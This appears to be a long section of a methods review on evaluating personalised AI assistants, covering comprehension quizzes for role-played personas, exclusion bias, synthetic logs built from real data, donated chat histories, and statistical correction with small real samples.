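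In *Talking to Your Data*, Kovacevic, Husler and colleagues (2026) had five members of their institute's scientific staff play two personas, a tired office worker and a stressed student, rather than act as themselves. Each persona came with two weeks of fitness-tracker data from a real person whose records fitted the description. Participants explored one persona's data with charts alone and the other's with charts and a talking agent. The persona's description and goals stayed on the screen so that participants didn't have to memorise them.

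At the end of each session, participants proposed changes to the persona's routine, and the researchers scored each proposal from 0 (vague) to 2 (a concrete plan based on the data). The average was 1.25 with the charts alone and 2.0 with the agent. This is similar to an application check, but the researchers had no answer key for what the office worker or the student would accept, so a plan could score 2 even if the persona would never follow it.

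Kovacevic and colleagues note that the role-play lacked the emotional stakes of personal health data. Participants' judgements in a role may also not carry over to their own data. They found the agent less demanding than the charts and rated it slightly higher for helping them towards specific, realistic actions, but four of the five said they would rather start with the charts if the data were their own.

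Some researchers only ask participants to confirm that they have understood. In *Vibe Check* (2025), participants read about their role, goals and constraints, confirmed that they understood them, and then planned a day trip to New York with an assistant. The median time for the whole study was under 15 minutes, so a longer check would have taken up a noticeable share of it. But people who have misread their instructions will usually still confirm that they understood them. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), participants similarly confirmed that they understood what the agent was and what it could do. They did not have to understand an invented user, because the researchers collected their real personal information to get authentic reactions.

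*The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) includes a proper test of whether people recognise an agent's personality, though not of whether they understand a user's preferences. In the test, 193 people each talked to one of eight agents for three minutes, then said whether it was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. "I am not sure" counted as wrong. They recognised the agent's attitude with high accuracy in every condition, but were less accurate about authority and reasoning in some combinations of traits. The overall results were statistically significant for all three traits, but a result can be significant even if many people misread the trait.

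These 193 people took the test instead of the main task, in which the agent asked for a donation. A separate test shows whether the material is clear without removing anyone from the main study, although it can't show which of the main participants misunderstood. The email researchers could give Dana's log to a separate group first and rewrite any entries that most of that group misread.

Researchers can also make a role easier to play. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), people played customers using a prepared deck of facts and options. Automated checks ensured that the options revealed nothing a customer couldn't know, allowed every goal to be reached, and contained no invented names or numbers. The researchers didn't tell people what manner to adopt. In the email study, a card listing Dana's rules would help in a similar way, since participants could look up the exception for Ruth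 instead of remembering it. The card would make comprehension questions almost pointless, but application and tracing would still be worth testing.

The 99 people who edited generated conversations for *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* had to apply the preferences by writing as the invented user would, which requires more understanding than choosing between two finished replies.

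### What people found in Alex's data

Alves and colleagues asked people to interpret an invented user's data in interviews averaging 94 minutes. At first, they told the 12 participants only that the study concerned possible uses of interaction data. Most participants didn't connect the data with personalising the interface, and thought instead about how people could change their own habits.

The researchers then introduced the idea of personalisation and showed participants a tool for rearranging an interface. After this, nine of the 12 found worthwhile changes from the charts and click maps alone, such as moving the most-clicked items to a better position. One reasoned that if Alex always scrolls to the bottom of a page, the content there might belong at the top. The three who needed more help included a participant with professional design experience, so expertise didn't fully explain who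 needed it. Another participant looked for mistakes in how Alex used the interface and, finding none, concluded that there was nothing to improve.

The reasoning about scrolling combines tracing and application, because the participant connected a pattern in the data to a change that would suit it. But nine out of 12 isn't a pass rate, because Alves and colleagues hadn't planted a preference for participants to find. A suggestion could be sensible without being what Alex wanted.

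The researchers describe the two personas, Alex and Chris, as "conversational scaffolds" that helped participants project their own experiences and concerns onto the scenarios. The researchers were not testing whether participants understood Alex. Each discussion started with the personas and then turned to the participant's own view. They acknowledge that fictional people and synthetic data may have limited how deeply participants discussed their routines and real privacy concerns. In the email study, such projection would be a mistake if participants were supposed to answer as Dana, but useful if that study's researchers wanted to know what participants would like for themselves.

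### Checking that the log shows the preference

Participants can't be expected to find a preference that the log doesn't reveal, so the log needs to be checked separately. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for MemPABench, a benchmark of how well assistants learn the way a user likes to be helped. Its four simulated users are anonymised versions of characters from two American sitcoms. Each has 14 preferences, such as how much explanation to give or whether the assistant may act without asking, set separately for work and personal life. The users express these preferences only by reacting to what the assistant does, for example by complaining that an answer was too long.

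Two annotators read 112 conversations, 28 from each user. For each one, they judged whether someone who saw only the visible conversation could identify the preference from the user's reactions. The answer was yes for 99.3%, and the annotators' agreement was 95.4% on a measure that corrects for chance. (That level of agreement implies that they differed on about five conversations, so the 99.3% probably reflects how the researchers settled those cases.)

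This is strong evidence that the logs express the preferences, but participants in a study could be much worse at recognising them. The annotators seem to have known which preference to look for, which makes hints easier to spot. Each conversation was also built around a single preference, whereas Dana's week 5 entry makes sense only when a reader combines several events. A stricter test would hide the planted preference and have the annotators choose it from a list. Like the outside raters of real conversations, the annotators could say what a log showed but not whether its owner would want an assistant to act on it.

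In the same benchmark, language models didn't always use the preferences they could see. Assistants with retrieval-based memory chose the user's preferred setting about 50% of the time, no better than assistants without memory. A memory file that the assistant read in full raised this to 59.2%. When the researchers supplied the preference outright, the assistants nearly always chose the right setting. For the five hardest settings, they chose correctly 96% of the time, but only 59% of their replies followed the preference well. One assistant, for example, chose the setting for hiding its reasoning and then gave three reasons for its answer. People may be better at this than models, but the result is a good reason to test whether participants can apply a preference separately from whether they understand it.

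### Judging data about oneself

People who look at their own histories can answer questions that an annotator or role-player can't. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) had a language model draw inferences from the exported chats of 18 regular ChatGPT users that went beyond what the users had stated. Each inference linked to the messages behind it, so users could trace it before judging it. Most users rated 12 inferences, six they had picked themselves and six the system had selected as especially sensitive, so the ratings don't describe a typical inference.

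The users rated 77.2% of the 215 inferences as accurate and 10.2% as both inaccurate and uncomfortable. In one case, a user had pasted in a job description, and the system treated a detail from it as a fact about the user. In another, it treated a one-off request as a habit. An outside reader might have caught the first mistake, but usually only the user knows whether a request was a one-off.

Users were also uncomfortable with 15 of the 166 inferences they considered accurate, and they saw little use in 23. One user accepted a conclusion about how she plans but couldn't see why the system would need to know it. So a participant's endorsement of a preference isn't enough to show that an assistant should act on it. A participant might share Dana's dislike of early meetings and still not want the assistant to mention it to a client.

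In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants compared AI personas without knowing which was which. Some personas drew on the participant's own chats or survey answers, and one, the "Anti-User", was meant to be the participant's opposite. Participants generally found the Anti-User easy to identify, which shows that they could recognise a bad match. But the test is lenient, because a persona that was only half accurate would still look good beside an opposite.

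Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) asked for more detailed judgements in *SWE-WhatIf*. Sixteen people who use coding agents each supplied a recording of one of their own sessions. A language model then simulated them in new versions of the session, with three different agents and up to three turns each. The participants judged each simulated reply, and said that 49% sounded like them, 38% partly did, and 13% didn't. Five found the simulation wordier or more formal than they were, and three said it kept insisting on things they would have let go.

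When asked about the simulation as a whole, 13 of the 16 participants agreed that it worded messages as they did, and 13 agreed that it made requests and reacted as they would. These answers are more favourable than the marks for individual replies. Researchers who ask a participant only whether Dana's preferences are "like yours" could get a similarly generous answer, so it would be better to ask about mornings, colleagues and clients separately.

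The simulation also treated anything the user hadn't objected to as acceptable. The researchers point out that a user might have been dissatisfied without saying so. A real user could correct that assumption, but Dana is simulated and can't be asked.

### A ten-question quiz

Suppose the email researchers write ten questions about Dana's log, each with four options, and set the pass mark at eight. Four questions test comprehension, two test tracing, and four test application. In one, participants choose the time Dana would accept for a supplier. In another, they choose the entry that shows Ruth is an exception.

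A participant who guesses has a 1 in 4 chance on each question. The probability of getting eight or more right is

(45 × 3² + 10 × 3 + 1) / 4¹⁰ = 436 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.04%

The denominator counts all possible sets of answers. There are 45 ways to choose two questions to get wrong and ten ways to choose one, with three wrong options for each question. There is one way to get everything right.

Partial knowledge is a more realistic problem than pure guessing:

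| Participant | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Guesses every answer | 0.04% |
| Rules out two options each time, then guesses | 5.5% |
| Knows five answers and guesses the rest | 10.4% |
| Has an 80% chance of getting each question right | 67.8% |
| Has a 90% chance of getting each question right | 93.0% |

The last two rows show that the quiz also fails some people who understand Dana fairly well. Among 20 participants who each have a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, one or two would fail on average.

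Participants may be able to rule out quiz options without reading the log, because they know what project managers are usually like. Li and colleagues found a similar problem with their sitcom characters. One model predicted 53.2% of a user's settings from the character's identity, but only 46.4% from the anonymised profile, when chance was 45.2%. The email researchers can test this by giving the quiz to a few people who haven't seen the log. If they get half the answers right, the questions are too easy to guess and need more plausible wrong options.

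A participant can also pass the test without understanding an important preference. If two questions concern Ruth, a participant could get both wrong and still pass with a score of eight. That participant might then mark the assistant down for offering Ruth 8.45, even though this is the correct response. The researchers should look at the results for each preference, and perhaps require correct answers about the preferences that matter for the rating task.

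If participants fail, the researchers can let them reread the log and try again. This is reasonable when the aim is to make sure everyone knows the rules, but the second attempt needs new questions so that people can't pass by eliminating answers they have learned are wrong.

### What a pass leaves open

A participant can score ten out of ten by knowing Dana's preferences without sharing them. To find out whether participants share them, the researchers can ask about their own habits, such as the earliest meeting they would happily accept. They should ask before handing out the log, in case reading it influences the answers.

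This also lets them check the role-play. If participants are rating as Dana would, early and late risers should give similar ratings to a reply that proposes 10.30. If late risers give much higher ratings, participants are probably answering for themselves, even if they did well in the quiz.

A log can have a high pass rate and still be unrealistic. Participants would probably score better after reading Dana's announcement in week 1 than after reading her unexplained calendar changes in week 5, even though real users may behave more like she does in week 5. If the researchers kept revising the log until everyone passed, they could easily end up with a user who announces all her preferences.

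Realism needs a separate test because a message could fit its persona perfectly and still be obviously machine-written. In one task in *PersonaFactory* (2026), raters compare a generated message with a description of the persona's chatting style and judge whether it fits without becoming a caricature. In another, they see generated messages mixed with an equal number of messages intended to be human-written and guess the origin of each. Even if a message fooled every rater, that would be little evidence about whether real people have Dana's combination of habits.

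### Who is left after exclusions

Excluding people who fail the quiz makes the remaining ratings easier to interpret, but it can change who those ratings represent. Suppose 100 people take part and half share Dana's dislike of mornings. If people who share it find her rule easier to remember, 90% of them might pass, compared with 60% of the others. That leaves 45 who share her preference and 30 who don't, which raises the first group's share from 50% to 60%. If the first group rates the assistant 4 on average and the second 2.5, the exclusions raise the overall rating from 3.25 to 3.4, and recruiting more people wouldn't correct this.

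The bias can be worse when a study compares two assistants and gives the quiz at the end. An assistant with memory might explain that it avoided the early morning because Dana prefers to start at ten. Its users would learn the preference from the assistant and pass more often. In the group whose assistant has no memory, only the people who had read the log carefully would pass. The people who passed in each group would then differ in how carefully they had read the log, as well as in which assistant they used, even though the researchers had assigned people at random.

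In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, exclusions affected the rolling-preferences group most, especially people writing for children. One rule removed anyone who left the first summary unchanged. This was close to a check of whether participants applied their preferences, because Gröner and Chiou assumed that the summary always needed editing for the assigned audience. Some of the people removed may not have been trying, but others may have understood the audience and thought the summary was fine.

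Giving the quiz before assigning people to an assistant avoids the uneven exclusions. People who fail never enter either group, so the comparison remains fair, although its results apply only to the kind of person who passes. The researchers should still report how many people failed and how those people's own preferences differed from those of the people who passed. If the quiz has to come at the end, the main analysis should include everyone, and the researchers should also report the results for only those who passed.

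## Combining synthetic logs with data from real users

Participants can pass a quiz on Dana's preferences without having any of those preferences themselves, so a study built on her log gives little evidence of how well the assistant would serve its actual users. Researchers can reduce this problem by adding real data in the five ways listed in the table, which are ordered by how much real data each needs about the individual in the test.

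| Method | What it repairs | Privacy or consent cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generate logs from anonymised real ones | Unrealistic timing, amounts and sequences of actions | Synthetic records may resemble real ones, and the original users may not know |
| Have people write dialogues with a model's guidance | Invented preferences | Low, since writers choose what to reveal |
| Give a test user someone else's public chats | Artificial messages and missing irrelevant ones | The writers may not have expected this use |
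| Ask participants to donate their own chats | Histories that belong to someone else | High, since chats contain sensitive details and mention other people |
| Test in participants' own accounts | Simulated memory and an artificial setting | Moderate, since researchers see the answers but not the history |

### Generating logs from real ones

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *LUNAR*, a benchmark published in August, had a language model write 12-week app histories for 150 users. The 143,008 records cover clothing, food, housing and travel. The model worked from anonymised logs of a large commercial service at every stage:

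1. It expanded a real user's demographic record into a profile of interests and habits.
2. It planned the user's weeks, then days, then time slots. Real spending totals and events guided the plan, so a real metro ride in the morning would lead to slots about commuting.
3. It wrote the records for each slot with the real records from the same time window in its prompt. The researchers then deleted the real ones.

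Zhang and colleagues also ran the generator without the real logs to see what those logs contributed, and compared both versions with a separate group of real users. The table gives each version's JS divergence from that group, with lower values indicating a closer match.

| Data compared with real users | Amounts spent | Timing of activities |
|---|---|---|
| Generated without real logs | 0.330 | 0.078 |
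| Generated with real logs | 0.105 | 0.060 |
| Other real users | 0.037 | 0.060 |

The real logs helped most with amounts. A model can't infer these from a description of someone's tastes, but it can more easily predict when people commute or eat. The confidence intervals for the two timing figures overlap so much that the improvement in timing could be due to chance.

LUNAR also matched the timing of real payments and journeys better than two other synthetic datasets did, with a divergence of 0.028 compared with 0.045 and 0.085 for the others. This comparison probably favours LUNAR, because the real users seem to come from the service whose logs guided its generator.

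The real logs had less influence on what the benchmark tests. For each of 300 requests, a model wrote a generic answer, worked out which kinds of record could improve it, and found or generated such records. A model also wrote the scoring criteria. Gemini 3 Flash scored 2.25 out of 5 without history and 3.90 with the full history, so the records made its answers more personal. But the people whose logs were used never said whether they would want such answers.

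Deleting the real records makes the dataset safer to release, but it doesn't guarantee anonymity. The real records constrained the timing, category and location of the new ones, and a person's movements over 12 weeks can identify them even without a name. Zhang and colleagues checked the data's quality and realism, but not whether anyone could recognise a real user. Their ethics statement says the anonymisation complied with regulations but doesn't mention consent.

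Real logs can also supply the order of actions in synthetic sessions. *SimTrace* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a project by Shopify and Columbia University, started with real sessions from online shops. It replaced identifiers with codes, reduced each product to a category and price range, and translated every event into one of nine general actions, such as searching or adding to the cart. A coding agent built a working copy of each shop with invented products, for about $60 in model fees. Another agent then shopped in the copy, using one real session as an outline. A checking step rejected any action that was impossible, strayed from the outline or seemed unlikely for a real person. The resulting dataset contains 1,513 sessions from five simulated shops.

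With Gemini 3 Flash as the agent, SimTrace came closer to real behaviour than four other methods on seven of eight measures, though only two of these differences were statistically significant. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it came closest on six. Most of the improvement seems to come from the real sessions rather than the elaborate agent. One measure is the number of edits needed to turn the synthetic sequence of actions into the real one, scaled from 0 (identical) to 1. Sessions generated from a persona alone scored 0.674. Adding a real session to the prompt lowered this to 0.218, and SimTrace lowered it further to 0.180. A score very close to 0 would be a warning sign, because the synthetic session would nearly copy a real user's session.

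Lu and colleagues also trained models on the synthetic sessions and tested them on real ones. These models were about as good at predicting whether a shopper would buy as models trained on the matching real sessions, scoring 65.5 against 64.4 on F1, a measure of accuracy. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −3 to +5 points, so the synthetic data could still be slightly worse.

Synthetic data helped less when it came from a setting similar to the one in the test, rather than from the same setting. The researchers trained a model to predict each shopper's next action on a different shopping platform, using 50 real sessions from that platform. Training only on SimTrace's sessions improved the original model by 12 to 21 percentage points, depending on the measure, but training only on the 50 real sessions improved it more. Training on both improved results by 1.5 to 8.5 points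 over the real sessions alone.

Lu and colleagues traced the gap to differences between the sites. The logs behind SimTrace mostly recorded clicks that opened a new page, so the model did not learn to scroll or browse through product photos. The other platform had review panels and recommendations that the original shops rarely had. Its search button submitted a query after the shopper had typed it, but the button in the original shops opened the search box, so the model clicked the button before typing.

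The synthetic sessions still helped where the 50 real ones contained too few examples. In 40 test cases, the shopper chose a suggested search term. The model got none of these right after training on real sessions alone and 22 right after training on both.

The email researchers could have the same problem if they generated histories from an older calendar app's logs. If that app recorded only confirmed meetings, the synthetic logs would contain no declined invitations, which are part of the evidence for Dana's ten o'clock rule. A few real logs from the new assistant might be more useful. But SimTrace needs some real logs to begin with, so it doesn't fully solve the cold start problem, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge.

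### Dialogues that people write

A log with realistic timing can still contain preferences that nobody holds. Joko, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Doing Personal LAPS*, collected real preferences by paying people to write dialogues about recipes or films. Each worker wrote up to three conversations, playing both the assistant and a user with the worker's own preferences. GPT-3.5 suggested what the assistant should do next, and the worker wrote the message. GPT-4 then listed the preferences in the conversation, and the worker corrected the list. This produced 1,406 dialogues and 11,215 preferences. The dialogues had a more varied vocabulary than those written entirely by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

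These workers supplied the preferences as well as the wording, unlike the people who edited PersonaGym's test conversations to fit invented profiles. But three sessions took about 65 minutes and cost £14 per person, and the email study has only an hour with each participant. The dialogues also record what people say they like, which may differ from what they would do over six weeks. Because the same person plays both parts, the assistant has less to clarify than in a conversation between two people.

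### Borrowed and donated histories

Public chat histories contain real users' requests, including the irrelevant ones that synthetic logs tend to lack. Researchers can place such a history before a test question and treat it as the test user's past, without recruiting anyone. But the history belongs to someone else, and the WildChat results on attribute extraction suggest that it may even mix several people's chats. Researchers can therefore use these histories to test how a long, messy past affects an assistant, but not whether the assistant suits the person using it.

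Researchers can ask participants to donate their own chats, but they may end up with very few usable histories. *Remembering Is Not Enough* obtained 22 from 281 eligible people. The median history contained 364 sessions, but 18 of the 22 donors were under 35, and people willing to share six months of chats may also differ from other users in ways that are harder to detect than age.

The researchers turned the 22 histories into 1,584 personas by varying tone and knowledge of health. They then simulated 14,256 long series of conversations with an assistant that remembered earlier sessions. In two-thirds of the simulations, the user had a mental health crisis halfway through. When the assistant gave advice in conversations about the crisis, it recommended longer-term steps too early 7.4% of the time, compared with 2.3% in similar calm stretches. Because all the simulations were based on the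 same 22 people, the researchers based their main comparisons on averages for each donor.

Even with donated chats, the simulated behaviour is partly invented. Three reviewers judged whether messages fitted a persona, without knowing that some were the donor's own. They accepted 87.9% of the simulated messages and 88.0% of the real ones. This is good evidence that the simulated messages were plausible, but a message can fit a persona without being what the donor would have written at that point. The crises also followed scripts that the researchers had designed with clinicians. The researchers recommend such simulations for auditing how an AI system behaves, but are more cautious about using them to predict what a person would do.

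Donation probably carries the highest privacy risk of the five methods. The researchers removed identifying details, but they warn that the remaining context could still identify someone and that a persona might preserve recognisable parts of a donor's life. They collected the chats through CANDOR, which lets people contribute selected portions of their digital histories. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) describes the system.

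Letting donors choose what to share gives them more control, but it can remove evidence the assistant needs. A donor who held back every message about work would leave the email assistant little to learn from. Donors also can't consent on behalf of the people they write about. If Dana were real and donated her emails, Ruth would appear in them even if she hadn't agreed.

### Tests in people's own accounts

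Participants who already use an assistant can test it in their own accounts, so they don't have to hand over their history. For *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the US. Each participant pasted prompts into their chatbot and copied the answers into a survey. Nine prompts asked for recommendations, such as films or restaurants, two tested medical knowledge and two tested moral judgement. The researchers used only 13 prompts because people dropped out of longer surveys in pilot tests.

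They also gave the prompts, without any history, to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the models that participants used. In three further versions, they added a "sock puppet", or simulated user, with a random WildChat history, the WildChat history most relevant to the question, or a written profile.

Answers to all nine recommendation prompts varied more in real accounts than without a history. When the prompt asked for companies, Tesla appeared in 93% of the answers without a history and 35% of those from real accounts. The two WildChat sock puppets produced less variety than the real accounts, while the profile tended to produce more. Testing with only WildChat histories would therefore have underestimated how much answers differ between users, and testing with only profiles would probably have overestimated it.

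However, the study measured variety only at the group level, and it recorded the chatbots' answers but not whether participants liked them. Some of the difference may also come from the apps, which can add hidden instructions or the user's location to a prompt. Comparing real accounts with memory on and off would show how much of the difference is due to the history.

Wang and colleagues also gave ten simulated users a 514-question knowledge test. One model's score varied between users by about 3.7 points, the gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. The researchers didn't repeat this test in real accounts because of the cost, so it's unclear whether scores vary as much for real users.

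Participants give up less privacy than with donation, but an answer can still reveal something personal, such as where the participant lives. Because researchers don't see the history, they can't check whether the assistant drew the right conclusion from it. The method also requires participants to already have an account they have used, which rules it out for the new email assistant.

### Correcting the result with a small real sample

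Researchers can also keep the synthetic logs and use a small group of real people to measure how wrong the results are. Suppose the email researchers want to know how much memory improves users' ratings. They test the assistant with and without memory on 1,000 synthetic users and find an average gain of 0.60 points.

They then recruit 50 real people who have histories of their own. For each person, they generate a matched synthetic log from the same kind of description they used for the 1,000, and use it to predict that person's gain. The predictions average 0.62, but the real gain averages 0.35. The synthetic logs have overstated the gain by 0.27, so the corrected estimate is

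0.60 − (0.62 − 0.35) = 0.33

This is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed to combine many machine predictions with a few real measurements. With N synthetic users and n real people, the general formula for an average is

estimate = average prediction for the N users − average of (prediction − real outcome) for the n people

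The 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the estimate by

1.96 × √(variance of prediction errors / n + variance of predictions / N)

For the 50 people alone, it extends by

1.96 × √(variance of real outcomes / n)

When N is large, the term divided by N is small. The correction therefore gives a narrower interval only if the prediction errors vary less from person to person than the real outcomes do. The average error doesn't affect the interval's width. If every prediction were exactly 0.27 too high, the researchers could subtract 0.27 and have perfect predictions.

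In the email example, suppose the real gains have a standard deviation of 1.0 and the predicted gains 0.8:

| Method | Standard deviation of prediction errors | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people alone | Not applicable | 0.35 ± 0.28 |
| Corrected, with good predictions | 0.6 | 0.33 ± 0.17 |
| Corrected, with poor predictions | 1.2 | 0.33 ± 0.34 |

If the predictions were poor, the researchers would have done better to ignore the 1,000 synthetic users. The data from the 50 people alone show that memory helps, but the corrected interval includes zero, so it leaves open whether memory helps.

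For the correction to help, the predictions must distinguish people who benefit a lot from those who benefit a little. In this example, that requires a correlation above about 0.4 between predicted and real gains. Simulated users may well fall short, since Kirk and colleagues found that their simulated users reproduced group preferences almost perfectly but predicted individual rankings poorly.

*PPI++* (2023) reduces the risk by giving predictions less weight when they are inaccurate. At half weight, the estimate would be 0.35 + 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.62) = 0.34. At zero weight, it would be 0.35, the result from the 50 people alone. Weighting limits the harm from poor predictions but doesn't make them more informative. With the best possible weight and unlimited synthetic users, the 50 people would be about as informative as 55 if the correlation between predictions and real outcomes were 0.3,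 and about as informative as 139 if it were 0.8.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, consider this kind of correction a better way to confirm a hypothesis than treating simulated and real participants as interchangeable. They cite a comparison with 156 published experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people were significant in the simulations. Hullman and colleagues still consider uncorrected simulations useful for exploratory work, such as finding confusing instructions before a study begins. They also warn that correction may improve precision only modestly when people's behaviour varies a lot.

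The basic method assumes that both groups come from one population. The researchers could meet this condition by randomly sampling 1,050 of a company's staff, recruiting 50 of them at random, and generating synthetic logs from descriptions of the other 1,000. Invented personas would usually violate this assumption. If most of the 1,000 personas were managers with crowded calendars, their average predicted gain might be 0.90. Subtracting 0.27 would give 0.63, nearly twice the gain the 50 real people had. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some cases where the populations differ. In the original example, the two average predictions, 0.60 and 0.62, are close, which is reassuring, but the groups could still differ in ways the predictions don't capture.

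The correction also depends on what the researchers measure in the 50 people. If the participants rated the assistant after it had read Dana's log, the 0.35 would describe the benefit of remembering Dana. To measure the benefit of remembering the participants themselves, the researchers need 50 real histories, which they would have to collect over time or ask people to donate.
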